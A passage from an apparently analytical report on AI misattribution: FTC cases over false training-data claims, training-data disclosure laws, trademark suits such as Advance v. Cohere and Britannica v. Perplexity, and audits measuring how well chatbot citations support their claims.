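The FTC became more cautious about some AI cases after the change of administration in January 2025. That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company. The order had banned Rytr from offering a service that generated customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to post fake ones.

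In its FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* the agency concluded that the complaint had never described a violation. The main theory had been that Rytr gave others the means to deceive. The FTC listed situations in which it accepts that theory:

- the supplier writes deceptive marketing material for others to use
- the product is inherently deceptive
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it.

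The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with Rytr. In the same order, the FTC promised to keep holding companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do.

The FTC was still using this theory in 2026, in a case that also involved a false claim about a source. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold an advertising service called Active Listening, which they said used AI to pick out relevant conversations that people's smart devices overheard. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. It accused the two smaller firms of giving Cox the means to deceive its customers by supplying marketing material and sales pitches. The FTC (2026) finalized the settlements, which totaled $930,000, in August. Unlike the IntelliVision and Workado orders,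 these settlements expressly prohibit misrepresentations about data, specifically about the collection and use of voice data.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC takes less action against AI tools themselves but continues to act against false claims about them. The FTC seems fairly unlikely to stop pursuing false claims about training data. Ferguson supported the charge over IntelliVision's claim to have trained on millions of faces "without reservation", and the FTC brought the Workado case while he was chairman.

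Under the Rytr reasoning, a company that sells a tool for building expert chatbots would probably not be liable merely because a customer could use it to build a fake Dr Lee. If the company also supplied the slogan "trained on Dr Lee's work" for customers to put on their websites, knowing that many of them had never used her work, it would look more like the firms that supplied Cox.

It is less clear how much the FTC would do about a training claim that implies nothing about performance. A music company might advertise a model "trained only on licensed songs". Some buyers would pay more for that because they want musicians to be paid, which should be enough to make the claim material. But the FTC's recent cases mostly concern products that didn't work as promised or business schemes that didn't earn what the seller promised.

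### How an outsider can check

Workado's claim was unusually easy to refute once someone knew which model it used, because the students had published their data and results. Most companies publish much less. Even public datasets can have unreliable licence labels. In the Data Provenance Initiative, a group led by Shayne Longpre and Robert Mahari traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70 per cent of the time and had error rates above 50 per cent. A developer who honestly copied a label could therefore advertise "trained only on data licensed for commercial use" and be wrong. The audit measured only licence errors, so its figures don't show how often companies misstate their models' training data.

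Two laws now require some developers to describe their training data publicly. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used and the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of text scraped, though smaller companies can list fewer domains. They also give information about user data and synthetic data, and report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

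California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI that developers offer to the public in the state. They must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including:

- the sources or owners
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- whether the data include copyrighted material
- whether the developer bought or licensed any of it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

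xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it while the case continued.

Developers' published documents vary a lot. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, completed the EU template for its small model SmolLM3, and the Swiss universities behind the open model Apertus completed it for their model. Both projects also publish detailed information about their data elsewhere, so readers can compare it with the completed templates. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted California summaries that mostly describe broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed material, user data and synthetic data.

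Neither law would have exposed IntelliVision or Workado, because face recognition software and a text detector don't generate content and aren't general-purpose models. This is a pity in IntelliVision's case, since California's questions about the number of data points and the use of synthetic data are close to the ones its customers needed to ask.

The laws would help only a little with Dr Lee. An EU summary might list the website of a journal that published her, which would show that the developer had collected text from the site but not that it had collected her papers. A California summary that gave only broad categories wouldn't even show that the developer had used the site. If the app company fine-tuned a model on her books and this materially changed the model's performance, AB 2013 would probably treat the company as a developer and require it to post its own summary. A customer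 could then compare that summary with the advertisement. If the advertisement named Lee but the summary listed only "licensed health content", the customer would at least know to ask whether that content included her books.

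## Invented articles under real publishers' names: Advance v. Cohere

Even an accurate summary of a model's training data can't show a user whether a particular answer came from the publication named on it. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *Forbes* and the owner of the *Guardian*, have sued the Canadian AI company Cohere, partly because, they say, its model wrote articles they had never published and put their names on them. On 13 November 2025 Judge McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, allowed those claims to go ahead. Her court, the federal Southern District of New York, is also hearing Angwin's suit and several similar cases brought by publishers.

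### What Cohere's model allegedly did

Cohere sells a family of language models called Command, mainly to businesses, and promotes it partly as a way to keep up with the news. Customers can use Command through a chat page or run it on their own computers, and Cohere offers a free trial online. Command works with retrieval on or off.

The publishers allege that, with retrieval on, the model fetches their articles and gives users full copies, long excerpts or close summaries, even of paywalled ones. In one example, it reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. These allegations concern copyright, and the text does carry the correct publisher's name.

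With retrieval off, Command cannot fetch articles. The publishers allege that if a user asks for a particular article anyway, Command will often make up the text and present it under the publisher's name. One would expect this from a system that predicts the next token, because a request that mentions a newspaper and a headline makes text in the form of a newspaper article likely, whether or not the weights contain anything about that article. The output looks much the same in either case.

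The publishers sued over the invented articles for trademark infringement and false designation of origin, a form of false association under section 43(a). Both claims require that the publishers own a valid mark, that Cohere used it in commerce without their consent, and that the use is likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of Cohere's goods. Cohere accepted that the marks were valid and disputed the rest.

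### Use in commerce

A company uses a mark in commerce for a service if it displays the mark when selling or advertising that service. Cohere argued that its customers buy access to a model rather than particular outputs, so it hadn't sold anyone an article under a publisher's name. It added that only one user sees each output, and that the publishers hadn't shown that any real customer had received an invented article.

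McMahon asked whether consumers saw the marks in connection with a commercial transaction. On the alleged facts they did, because the names appeared to people using the free trial, which Cohere offers to win paying customers. She also accepted that a reader who trusts the invented article is less likely to visit the newspaper, which then loses traffic and subscriptions. The lack of a real customer didn't matter at this stage, since a claim can proceed on what a plaintiff's own investigators obtained.

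Cohere also said that it doesn't put the marks on anything to pass it off as the publishers' work. McMahon answered that the publishers were alleging that it did exactly that, and called theirs "a classic passing-off claim".

Her point about the free trial applies less easily to a business that has already paid and runs Command on its own computers. The business sees the same names, but Cohere isn't trying to sell it anything at that moment. The argument about lost readers covers this situation better.

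### Likelihood of confusion

To decide whether consumers are likely to be confused, courts in New York usually weigh eight factors, including the strength of the mark, the similarity of the two marks, the defendant's good faith and the sophistication of the buyers. Cohere objected that the publishers hadn't addressed these factors or given a real example of a confused customer.

McMahon held that they didn't need to. The factors help a court compare two marks that are merely similar, but the names in Command's outputs were indistinguishable from the publishers' own.

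This shortcut works when two companies sell handbags under the same label. It is less helpful with a chatbot, because even an accurate citation of the *Guardian* uses the newspaper's exact name. The identical name doesn't show whether a reader thought the newspaper wrote the text or was only the source of its facts.

McMahon gave a second reason, which is more useful for this purpose. She found confusion plausible on the publishers' other allegations:

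- The public associates their names with reliable reporting.
- Command competes with them when it delivers news.
- A user can't readily see that the text is wrong.
- The publishers have announced licences with other AI companies.

The last allegation matters because, as with Expert Review, each licence a newspaper signs with one AI company gives users more reason to assume that it has signed with the others.

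Some of the eight factors could still help Cohere later. Its customers are mostly businesses, and an employee who has switched retrieval off may well know that the model can't look up today's news. If the publishers never find a customer who was fooled, that will also count against them, though it won't necessarily defeat the claim.

### Nominative fair use and the Chanel handbag

Cohere also relied on nominative fair use, the rule that a business may name another's product if it doesn't imply a connection. In *Tiffany v. eBay*, one of the cases McMahon relied on for the rule, eBay had used the jeweller's name to advertise genuine Tiffany goods that people sold on its site. Cohere argued that it did much the same when a user asked for an article from a named newspaper and the model repeated the name to identify what the user had asked for. Cohere said that whether the text is real "has no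 bearing on the nature of the use".

The publishers replied that by this logic anyone could use the Chanel mark to identify handbags that Chanel hadn't made. McMahon agreed. The defence doesn't allow a company to falsely attribute its own goods to the owner of the mark.

The comparison works because nominative fair use requires the name to refer to a real product. If a model summarises an article that the *Guardian* published, the newspaper's name refers to that article. The alleged Cohere outputs put the newspaper's name on an article that the model wrote instead of the one that the user wanted.

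It works less well for a sentence like "According to the *Guardian*, the minister resigned on Tuesday." If the *Guardian* didn't report this, the chatbot has misrepresented its coverage but hasn't supplied a counterfeit *Guardian* article. The claims against Cohere concern whole articles, so McMahon didn't have to decide how the law applies to a false "according to".

Her conclusion was also more cautious than the heading above it, "The Nominative Fair Use Doctrine Does Not Apply". She wrote that she doubted the defence applied on these facts but would not decide its merits on a motion to dismiss.

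### Dastar and reverse passing off

Finally, Cohere argued that trademark law shouldn't apply to "communicative products" such as a model's answers. It relied on *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision.

Fox owned the television rights to General Eisenhower's memoir of the Second World War and had a series made from it in 1949. Fox didn't renew the copyright on the series, which expired in 1977. In 1995 Dastar, a small video company, took tapes of the series, cut it to about half its length, added new titles and packaging, and sold the result as its own without mentioning the original makers.

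Passing off means presenting one's own product as someone else's, as when a workshop sews "Chanel" into its handbags. Fox accused Dastar of the opposite, reverse passing off, in which a seller presents someone else's product as its own. Fox argued that Dastar had misstated the "origin" of the videos. The Supreme Court held that the origin of goods is the producer of the physical goods on sale, not the author of the ideas or words in them. Dastar had produced the cassettes, so it had not misstated their origin. A broader reading would have let Fox use trademark law to control a work whose copyright had run out.

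McMahon read *Dastar* narrowly, as barring only reverse passing off claims that rest solely on the taking of someone's content, and not claims of ordinary passing off. The definition in *Dastar* arguably helps the publishers, because Cohere's model produced the invented article and the label names someone else. Cohere could still point out that the Supreme Court was discussing physical goods, not text on a screen, and another judge might find that more persuasive.

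If McMahon is right, the Lanham Act treats the two kinds of misattribution very differently. Suppose a user asks the health app for Dr Lee's paper on ankle sprains, and it invents one under her name. Lee could have a claim for passing off if her name has commercial value. If the app instead copies a page of her real paper and presents it as its own advice, *Dastar* probably rules out a claim for reverse passing off, so she has to rely on copyright. Even copyright would have been little help to Helen Nissenbaum when Claude explained contextual integrity to Geddes without mentioning her, because copyright doesn't protect theories.

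A developer worried only about trademark claims could therefore reduce the risk by having its model stop naming sources. Users would be less likely to blame a newspaper for something it didn't write, but they would lose their easiest way of checking an answer.

### What the ruling left undecided

Like the judges in *Young* and *Lovo*, McMahon was ruling on a motion to dismiss and took the allegations as true. She didn't find that Command invents articles at any particular rate, that anyone outside the publishers' own investigations had received one, or that a reader had been confused.

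Cohere probably has the evidence on the first two points. The publishers will have a much stronger case if its logs show that thousands of people asked for specific articles with retrieval off than if almost all the requests came from the publishers' investigators. Logs are less helpful for establishing whether readers were confused, because they record what appeared on the screen, not how readers understood it.

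### Real articles with paragraphs missing

An answer can also mislead when the named source is real and every word in the answer comes from it. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster made this argument to the same court in March 2026, when they sued OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI*, four of their five counts concern copyright and one concerns trademarks. *Citation frustration part II*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, divides the trademark count into two theories. The first, which matches the theory in the Cohere case, is that ChatGPT makes things up and attributes them to Britannica. The second is that ChatGPT omits or changes parts of Britannica's text without telling the user, and presents the result as a reproduction.

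OpenAI responded publicly that its models "are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use", which addresses the copyright counts. But as Reed Smith point out, the trademark count doesn't depend on copying and could succeed even if OpenAI had the right to train on the encyclopaedia.

Britannica (2025) had given two examples of omissions six months earlier, in a similar suit against Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes answers with links to its sources. In the first, a user asked for the exact passages from Britannica's article on Druids, and Perplexity reproduced some paragraphs word for word but left others out. In the second, the user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics and then for its exact passages. Perplexity copied the sections of the article "Physics" on quantum mechanics and fundamental forces but skipped the sections between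 them, on relativistic mechanics and conservation laws. Britannica says Perplexity didn't disclose the gaps, so a user would think the article was complete.

The physics example is fairly weak. "Exact passages" doesn't mean "the whole article", and someone who asked about quantum physics may have been content without the section on relativity. The request is also unusual. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) describes a motion about the copyright claims in which Perplexity argued that Britannica's case over its outputs depended on "atypical usage", and it could argue the same here.

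*Gilliam* is the best precedent for the theory, but its facts were stronger than Britannica's because the cuts gave viewers a false idea of Monty Python's work. Leaving out a section on conservation laws doesn't give readers a false idea of quantum mechanics. Britannica would have a better example in an omission that changed what the reader concluded, as when the health app drops the words "unless they might have a fracture" from Lee's advice on walking.

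Perplexity could address Britannica's trademark claim by reproducing the whole article, but that would strengthen Britannica's copyright claim. The simpler solution is to mark omissions or label the text as excerpts.

Britannica sued a third AI company, Anthropic, in Delaware on 4 December 2026. Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing tools, describes claims about training, retrieval and nearly word-for-word copying by Claude. It mentions no trademark claim, but it is a short summary and could easily have left one out. In any case, near-perfect copies of real articles would be poor evidence of passing off.

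### Dilution needs a famous name

Owners of famous marks can also claim dilution, which doesn't require confusion. The owner has to show that the defendant began using the mark in commerce after the mark became famous, and that the use is likely to make it less distinctive (blurring) or damage its reputation (tarnishment). This claim could suit a newspaper, because a reader who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer may still think less of the newspaper named as the source of a false story.

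Dilution claims are difficult because the mark must be famous, meaning widely recognized by the general public of the United States. Ziff Davis, which publishes *Mashable*, CNET, *PCMag* and other titles, accused OpenAI of diluting seven of its marks through outputs that misattributed content to its titles. In December 2025, Judge Stein let the claim proceed for MASHABLE and dismissed it for the other six (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

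Ziff Davis had stated that *Mashable* built its readership, won its awards and earned its revenue "under the MASHABLE Mark", but had made no such statement about the other six sites. For those six, Stein held, it had shown at most that the brands were well known. Popularity doesn't explain the result, because *Mashable* had 12.9 million visitors a month and the others had between 3.2 million and 23.9 million. Stein had accepted an earlier dilution claim in *New York Times Co. v. Microsoft*, where the publications had existed for a long time, circulated nationwide and won many awards.

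His December ruling on dilution dealt only with fame, not with whether a false attribution harms a mark, so he had no reason to discuss what users believe. A dilution claim also wouldn't help most of the people and publications that AI systems name. Dr Lee, for example, may be well known to sports physicians and injured runners, but the general public has never heard of her.

### The claims against Perplexity

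Perplexity also faces trademark claims from several publishers, all of which sued in New York. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* were early plaintiffs, followed by Britannica, the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* in 2025 and CNN in May 2026.

These cases have produced little law on attribution so far. Dow Jones won a ruling in August 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) describes it as a decision on whether a New York court could hear the case. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones and Company Inc v Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) says the judge considered the Lanham Act claim separately, but only to decide that New York was the right venue. In April 2026 Perplexity (2026) asked the court to dismiss the *Times*'s trademark claims as well.

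Perplexity's main answer to the *Times*, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*, is that merely citing a source doesn't suggest to consumers that the source is affiliated with the product. This must be right for ordinary citations. A student who cites the *Times* in an essay doesn't lead the teacher to think the *Times* helped write it. If every citation implied approval, nobody could cite a newspaper without permission. Mehrotra had the same worry about attribution.

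The answer is less convincing for some of the outputs that CNN (2026) describes in its complaint. When a user asked Perplexity's chatbot about Comet Plus, one of the company's subscription products, the chatbot replied that CNN was part of a "premium news bundle", similar in spirit to Apple News Plus. CNN says no such option exists. This output expressly states that the two companies do business together, so it isn't a citation. Their contracts, or the lack of any, should show whether the statement was true.

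In another of CNN's examples, a user asked for quotations from Mikel Arteta, the manager of Arsenal football club, and got nonsense such as "I burn every of blood this football to make it better". When the user asked why the quotations looked wrong, the chatbot blamed CNN, suggesting bad transcription, machine translation or copy-editing. The user probably didn't think that CNN had made or approved the chatbot's answer. The harm comes from a false belief about what CNN published, and it isn't clear that a legal claim about origin or sponsorship covers that.

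Perplexity's promises may make such beliefs more reasonable. Britannica quotes its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, as saying that a core principle of the product is "only say what you can cite". He has also defended the product by saying that the sources appear at the top of each answer and are easy to click. Britannica replies that hardly anyone clicks through to its sites, and CNN argues that attribution makes readers more willing to trust the summary alone. A link protects readers who follow it, but for everyone else a wrong citation may be worse than none, because it makes the error look like a newspaper's reporting.

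### What readers think a newspaper's name means

Someone who sees "the *Guardian*" in a chatbot's answer could believe that the newspaper wrote the words, that it approved or licensed the answer, or only that it reported the facts.

The answer's format probably matters a great deal. A user who asks for a particular article and gets a headline, a byline and 600 words under the newspaper's name would naturally conclude that the newspaper wrote them. "According to the *Guardian*" normally means that the newspaper reported the facts and someone else is summarising them. A small link after a sentence suggests the same thing, perhaps more weakly. Few readers are likely to infer the newspaper's approval from a link, although the growing number of licences could change that.

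Passing off fits the first belief and false endorsement the second. The third is harder to place in trademark law, though it may be the most common. When one newspaper misreports another, the usual remedy is a correction, or a libel suit in a bad case. A publisher could try a false advertising claim, but it would have to persuade a court that an answer to one user's question is commercial advertising or promotion. The FTC's test doesn't have this limit, and it could cover a material false belief about what the *Guardian* reported even if users don't think the newspaper approved the answer. The FTC might still treat an isolated mistake as a hallucination rather than a deceptive practice.

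A survey like those that courts already use in trademark cases could test these guesses about readers. Researchers would recruit people who use the product, in Cohere's case mostly office workers, and randomly assign them to three groups. All three would read the same invented news story. The first group would see it laid out as a *Guardian* article, the second would see it introduced with "According to the *Guardian*", and the third, the control group, would see it without any newspaper's name. Each screen would include whatever disclaimers the real product shows.

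Everyone would first say in their own words who had written the text. They would then say whether the *Guardian* had written it, approved it or reported the facts in it, and could choose more than one answer or "don't know". The control group is necessary because some people will guess a well-known newspaper whatever they see.

With 400 people in each group, the results might look like this. The figures are invented.

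| Belief about the *Guardian* | Laid out as its article | "According to the *Guardian*" | No newspaper named |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote these words. | 60% | 14% | 11% |
| It approved or licensed the answer. | 35% | 21% | 17% |
| It reported these facts. | 70% | 72% | 15% |

Courts compare a test group with the control group, and tend to treat a gap of roughly 15 percentage points or more as support for a finding of confusion. These figures would support the publishers' claim over the invented article, where the gaps are 49 points on authorship and 18 on approval. They would not support a claim against Perplexity over the words "according to", where the gaps are 3 and 4 points and could easily be due to chance. But a court that asked only about authorship and approval would miss that 72 per cent of the "according to" group wrongly believed the *Guardian* had reported the story, against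 15 per cent of the control group.

The survey should also ask people whom they would blame if the story turned out to be false, since the reviews that blamed King for the film helped him in court. If most people in the second group blamed the chatbot, CNN's fear for its reputation would look exaggerated. If most blamed the newspaper, the newspaper would have evidence of real damage, even among readers who knew it hadn't written the answer.

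## Citations in AI answers: whether the source says it, and whether the model used it

People who use AI search mostly see claims about sources as small links or numbers at the end of a sentence. A reader may take such a link to mean that the linked page contains the statement (support) or that the model used the page in producing the statement (faithfulness). A reader can check support by opening the page, but checking faithfulness requires evidence from inside the system.

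### How a citation gets attached

In many RAG systems the model adds citations as it writes. The developer numbers the retrieved passages and tells the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage it draws on. The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of the text, and nothing in the process records which passage affected the sentence.

Other systems write the answer first, then run a separate search for a passage that resembles each sentence and attach a link to it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations are unfaithful by design, since the search can't have influenced a sentence that already existed. The citations can still help a reader check the sentence, much as a fact-checker's footnotes do.

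When the model adds the citations itself, it may choose them for weak reasons. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which parts change the output. The paper identifies the parts that control whether the model attaches a citation to a factual answer, and concludes that this depends heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage mentions the same person or thing as the sentence. A much larger model might rely less on such cues.

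### Three ways a citation can fail

Suppose the health app tells a patient to start walking on a sprained ankle within two days, and cites a paper by Dr Lee.

The cited paper may not exist. Chatbots without retrieval, such as early versions of ChatGPT, often invented titles and authors. Retrieval makes this less likely, because the system can copy the link from a document it fetched. A patient who clicks an invented link will usually notice.

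The paper may exist but not contain the advice. Perhaps Lee was writing about knees, or recommended two days only for mild sprains. The patient then has to read the paper to discover the problem, and may need some medical knowledge to recognise it.

The paper may also contain exactly this advice without having influenced the answer. Many websites recommend walking early on a sprain, so the model could have learned the advice in pretraining, written the sentence from its weights and then picked Lee's paper because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Even if the patient finds the advice in the paper, they still won't know whether the app used the paper.

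Even when the patient gets sound advice, this last failure matters if the company sells "answers from Dr Lee's research", because that phrase describes where the answers come from. It also matters when the source changes. If Lee revises her advice from two days to four and the company updates its index, a model that relies on her paper will change its answer, but one that relies on its weights may go on recommending two days under her name.

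Wallat and colleagues propose a formal definition that is stricter than the one above because it also requires support. A citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Either of the last two conditions can hold without the other. For example, a model might read Lee's paper on knees and wrongly apply its timetable to an ankle. The model would have used the paper, but the paper wouldn't support the answer.

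### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support with two fractions:

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ all sentences that need a source

Here is an invented answer from the Lee app, with four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
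|---|---|---|
| Most mild ankle sprains heal within six weeks. | A and B | A. Source B is about knees. |
| You can usually start walking within two days. | C and D | C and D |
| Icing the ankle halves the recovery time. | E | None. Source E reports only that ice eases pain. |
| A compression bandage reduces swelling. | None | A, but the app didn't cite it here. |

Three of the five citations support their sentences, so precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. Only the first two of the four sentences have the support they need, so recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent.

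A developer can raise precision or recall without making the answer much better. Deleting the citations to B and E would raise precision to 100 per cent and leave recall at 50 per cent. Attaching all five sources to every sentence would raise recall to 75 per cent, because A supports the sentence about bandages, but precision would be 20 per cent, with only four of the 20 citations right. Anyone who advertises one of these figures should also give the other.

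Neither fraction measures whether the answer is true. Source A may be wrong, and the sentence about ice could be right even though E doesn't show it. The fractions also don't measure faithfulness, since the app could have added all three good citations afterwards.

### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries, written by Google's Gemini model, that appear above ordinary search results and link to web pages. Three teams have recently measured how well the linked pages support the summaries, and their results differ widely.

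*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is the newest audit and has the worst result. Over three days in September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by doctors. Google produced an overview for 96.4 per cent of the questions. The researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements and used an automatic classifier, HallOumi, to compare the cited statements with their sources.

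Agnoli and colleagues could check only about half of the statements, 12,175. Another 4,996 were factual claims with no citation. The rest were headings or conversational text, or cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't open and had no support in the pages they could. HallOumi classed 47.1 per cent of the checkable statements as supported, but in a sample of 100 it accepted only 54, while human coders accepted 67. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimate that 56.7 per cent were supported, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 per cent.

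That figure is close to a measure of precision, counted by statement instead of by citation. The paper's numbers also allow a rough estimate of recall. About 6,900 of the 12,175 checkable statements (56.7 per cent) had support. Adding the uncited factual claims gives 17,171 statements that needed a source, and about 40 per cent of these had a source that supported them.

In reply to a parent whose child had bumped their head, one overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction. Overviews on high-risk questions were also more likely to cite no sources (17.6 per cent, against 6.4 per cent on low-risk questions). The gap was smaller among short questions.

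Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found much better support. In March and April 2026 they submitted 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. They used another company's language model to split the text into 98,020 single claims and compare each one with the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0 per cent of the claims, did not mention 7.0 per cent, contradicted 2.7 per cent, and conflicted with one another on 1.4 per cent.

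Even the 11.0 per cent failure rate may be too high. The researchers didn't read social media or video pages, and if those pages supported every fact in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. They also captured some weather pages hours or days after Google did, and the forecasts had changed by then.

Oumi, the start-up that makes HallOumi, did the third audit for the *New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, and found that about 91 per cent of the overviews gave the right answer. The cited sources supported only 67 per cent of the claims, and 39 per cent of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

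| Audit | Questions | Where the checker looked for support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, many about sport | Any page cited anywhere in the overview | 89% of single facts |
| Oumi | Short, difficult factual questions | The passages that Google's links point to | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | The pages cited for the statement | 57% of checkable statements |

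Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the teams counted. If a sentence contains three facts and each has an 89 per cent chance of being supported, the whole sentence has only about a 70 per cent chance (0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89), assuming the errors are independent. A fact is also easier to find somewhere in eight cited pages than in the page or passage attached to one sentence. The questions matter too. Xu and colleagues found 94.8 per cent support on health topics, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews, and the searches were much simpler than those in HealthBench.

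The narrower tests are closer to what readers expect, which is to find a sentence's content at the link that follows it. Someone who reads all eight pages will find support for more sentences, but few people will read them all. For ordinary searches, the share of sentences supported by their own links may well be above 57 per cent, because ordinary questions are easier, and below 89 per cent.

According to The Decoder, Google told reporters that Oumi's study had "serious holes". Google objected that people don't search for the kinds of questions in SimpleQA and that some of the dataset's official answers are wrong. The first objection is fair. Wrong official answers could distort the accuracy score but not the figure for support, because the checker compared the overviews with the cited passages without using the official answers. Oumi has an interest in the result because it sells a platform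 for building checking models like the one it used.

That test was run in October 2025 and again in February 2026, and Google upgraded the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 in between. Their accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. A more capable model may be able to answer more questions without looking them up, in which case the pages it links to have less influence on what it writes.

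Google also describes the overviews in general as presenting information "backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 per cent of the websites cited in an overview didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search. These sites were slightly more credible than the cited sites that did appear, so readers weren't necessarily worse off. But many users would take "top web results" to mean the results listed below the summary, and in that sense the claim is wrong for nearly a third of the cited sites.

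### News and medical answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for accuracy and 14 per cent for missing context.

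Gemini raised the average a lot. Journalists found serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 per cent of its answers. In 54 per cent, it used phrases such as "according to" a broadcaster but either gave no link or linked to another source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a satirical Radio France programme and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

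The test's wording may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Most people don't phrase their questions that way, but those who ask for a particular newspaper have reason to care whether the answer came from it.

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced links to pages that didn't exist, some of them on the broadcasters' sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles. Perplexity found nothing about the Musk salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site, and so wrote that, according to the broadcaster, Musk hadn't made one. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references it saw as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

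Among the assistants' answers that the BBC's journalists rated, the share with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026, so a newer round had apparently not replaced them. The figures describe models that are now more than a year old.

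The broadcasters counted whole answers, which gives worse figures than counting statements, because one bad citation makes the whole answer count as faulty. In the Google audit by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported 89 per cent of the facts, but only 42 per cent of the overviews were fully supported. Wu and colleagues found the same effect with SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical references published in 2025 that covered seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements lacked support, but nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

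### Legal research tools that promised no hallucinations

Lawyers particularly need reliable citations, since judges have punished several of them for filing briefs with invented cases. Companies that sell legal research tools advertised RAG as the solution. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* quotes 2023 statements from Casetext on "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters on avoiding them, and LexisNexis on "hallucination-free" legal citations.

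*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, published version, 2025) tested these promises. The researchers wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered them before running the test, according to their summary, Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) and Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) each gave wrong information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (also Thomson Reuters) did so about a third of the time. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports a rate of 43 per cent for the general-purpose model GPT-4, so the specialised tools were a real improvement.

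Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong, or if it described the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support it. Few of the failures involved invented cases. Westlaw's tool, for example, attributed a statement to the federal bankruptcy rules that the rules don't contain, and Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion decision *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had since overruled.

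The companies disputed what the results meant. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed that Westlaw's tool was accurate about 90 per cent of the time when used the way customers used it. The first version of the study had tested Practical Law because the researchers couldn't get access to Westlaw's main research tool, which they added after Thomson Reuters complained. LexisNexis said it had promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents, not that its answers would be perfect.

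The LexisNexis defence is plausible on its wording alone. A computer can reliably confirm that every linked case exists by looking it up in the company's database, but someone or something has to read the case to confirm that it supports the sentence. "Hallucination-free citations" can therefore be true if it means that the cases exist and false if it means that they support what the answer says, much as the Clearblue test's "weeks" were correct by one measure and wrong by the one buyers had in mind.

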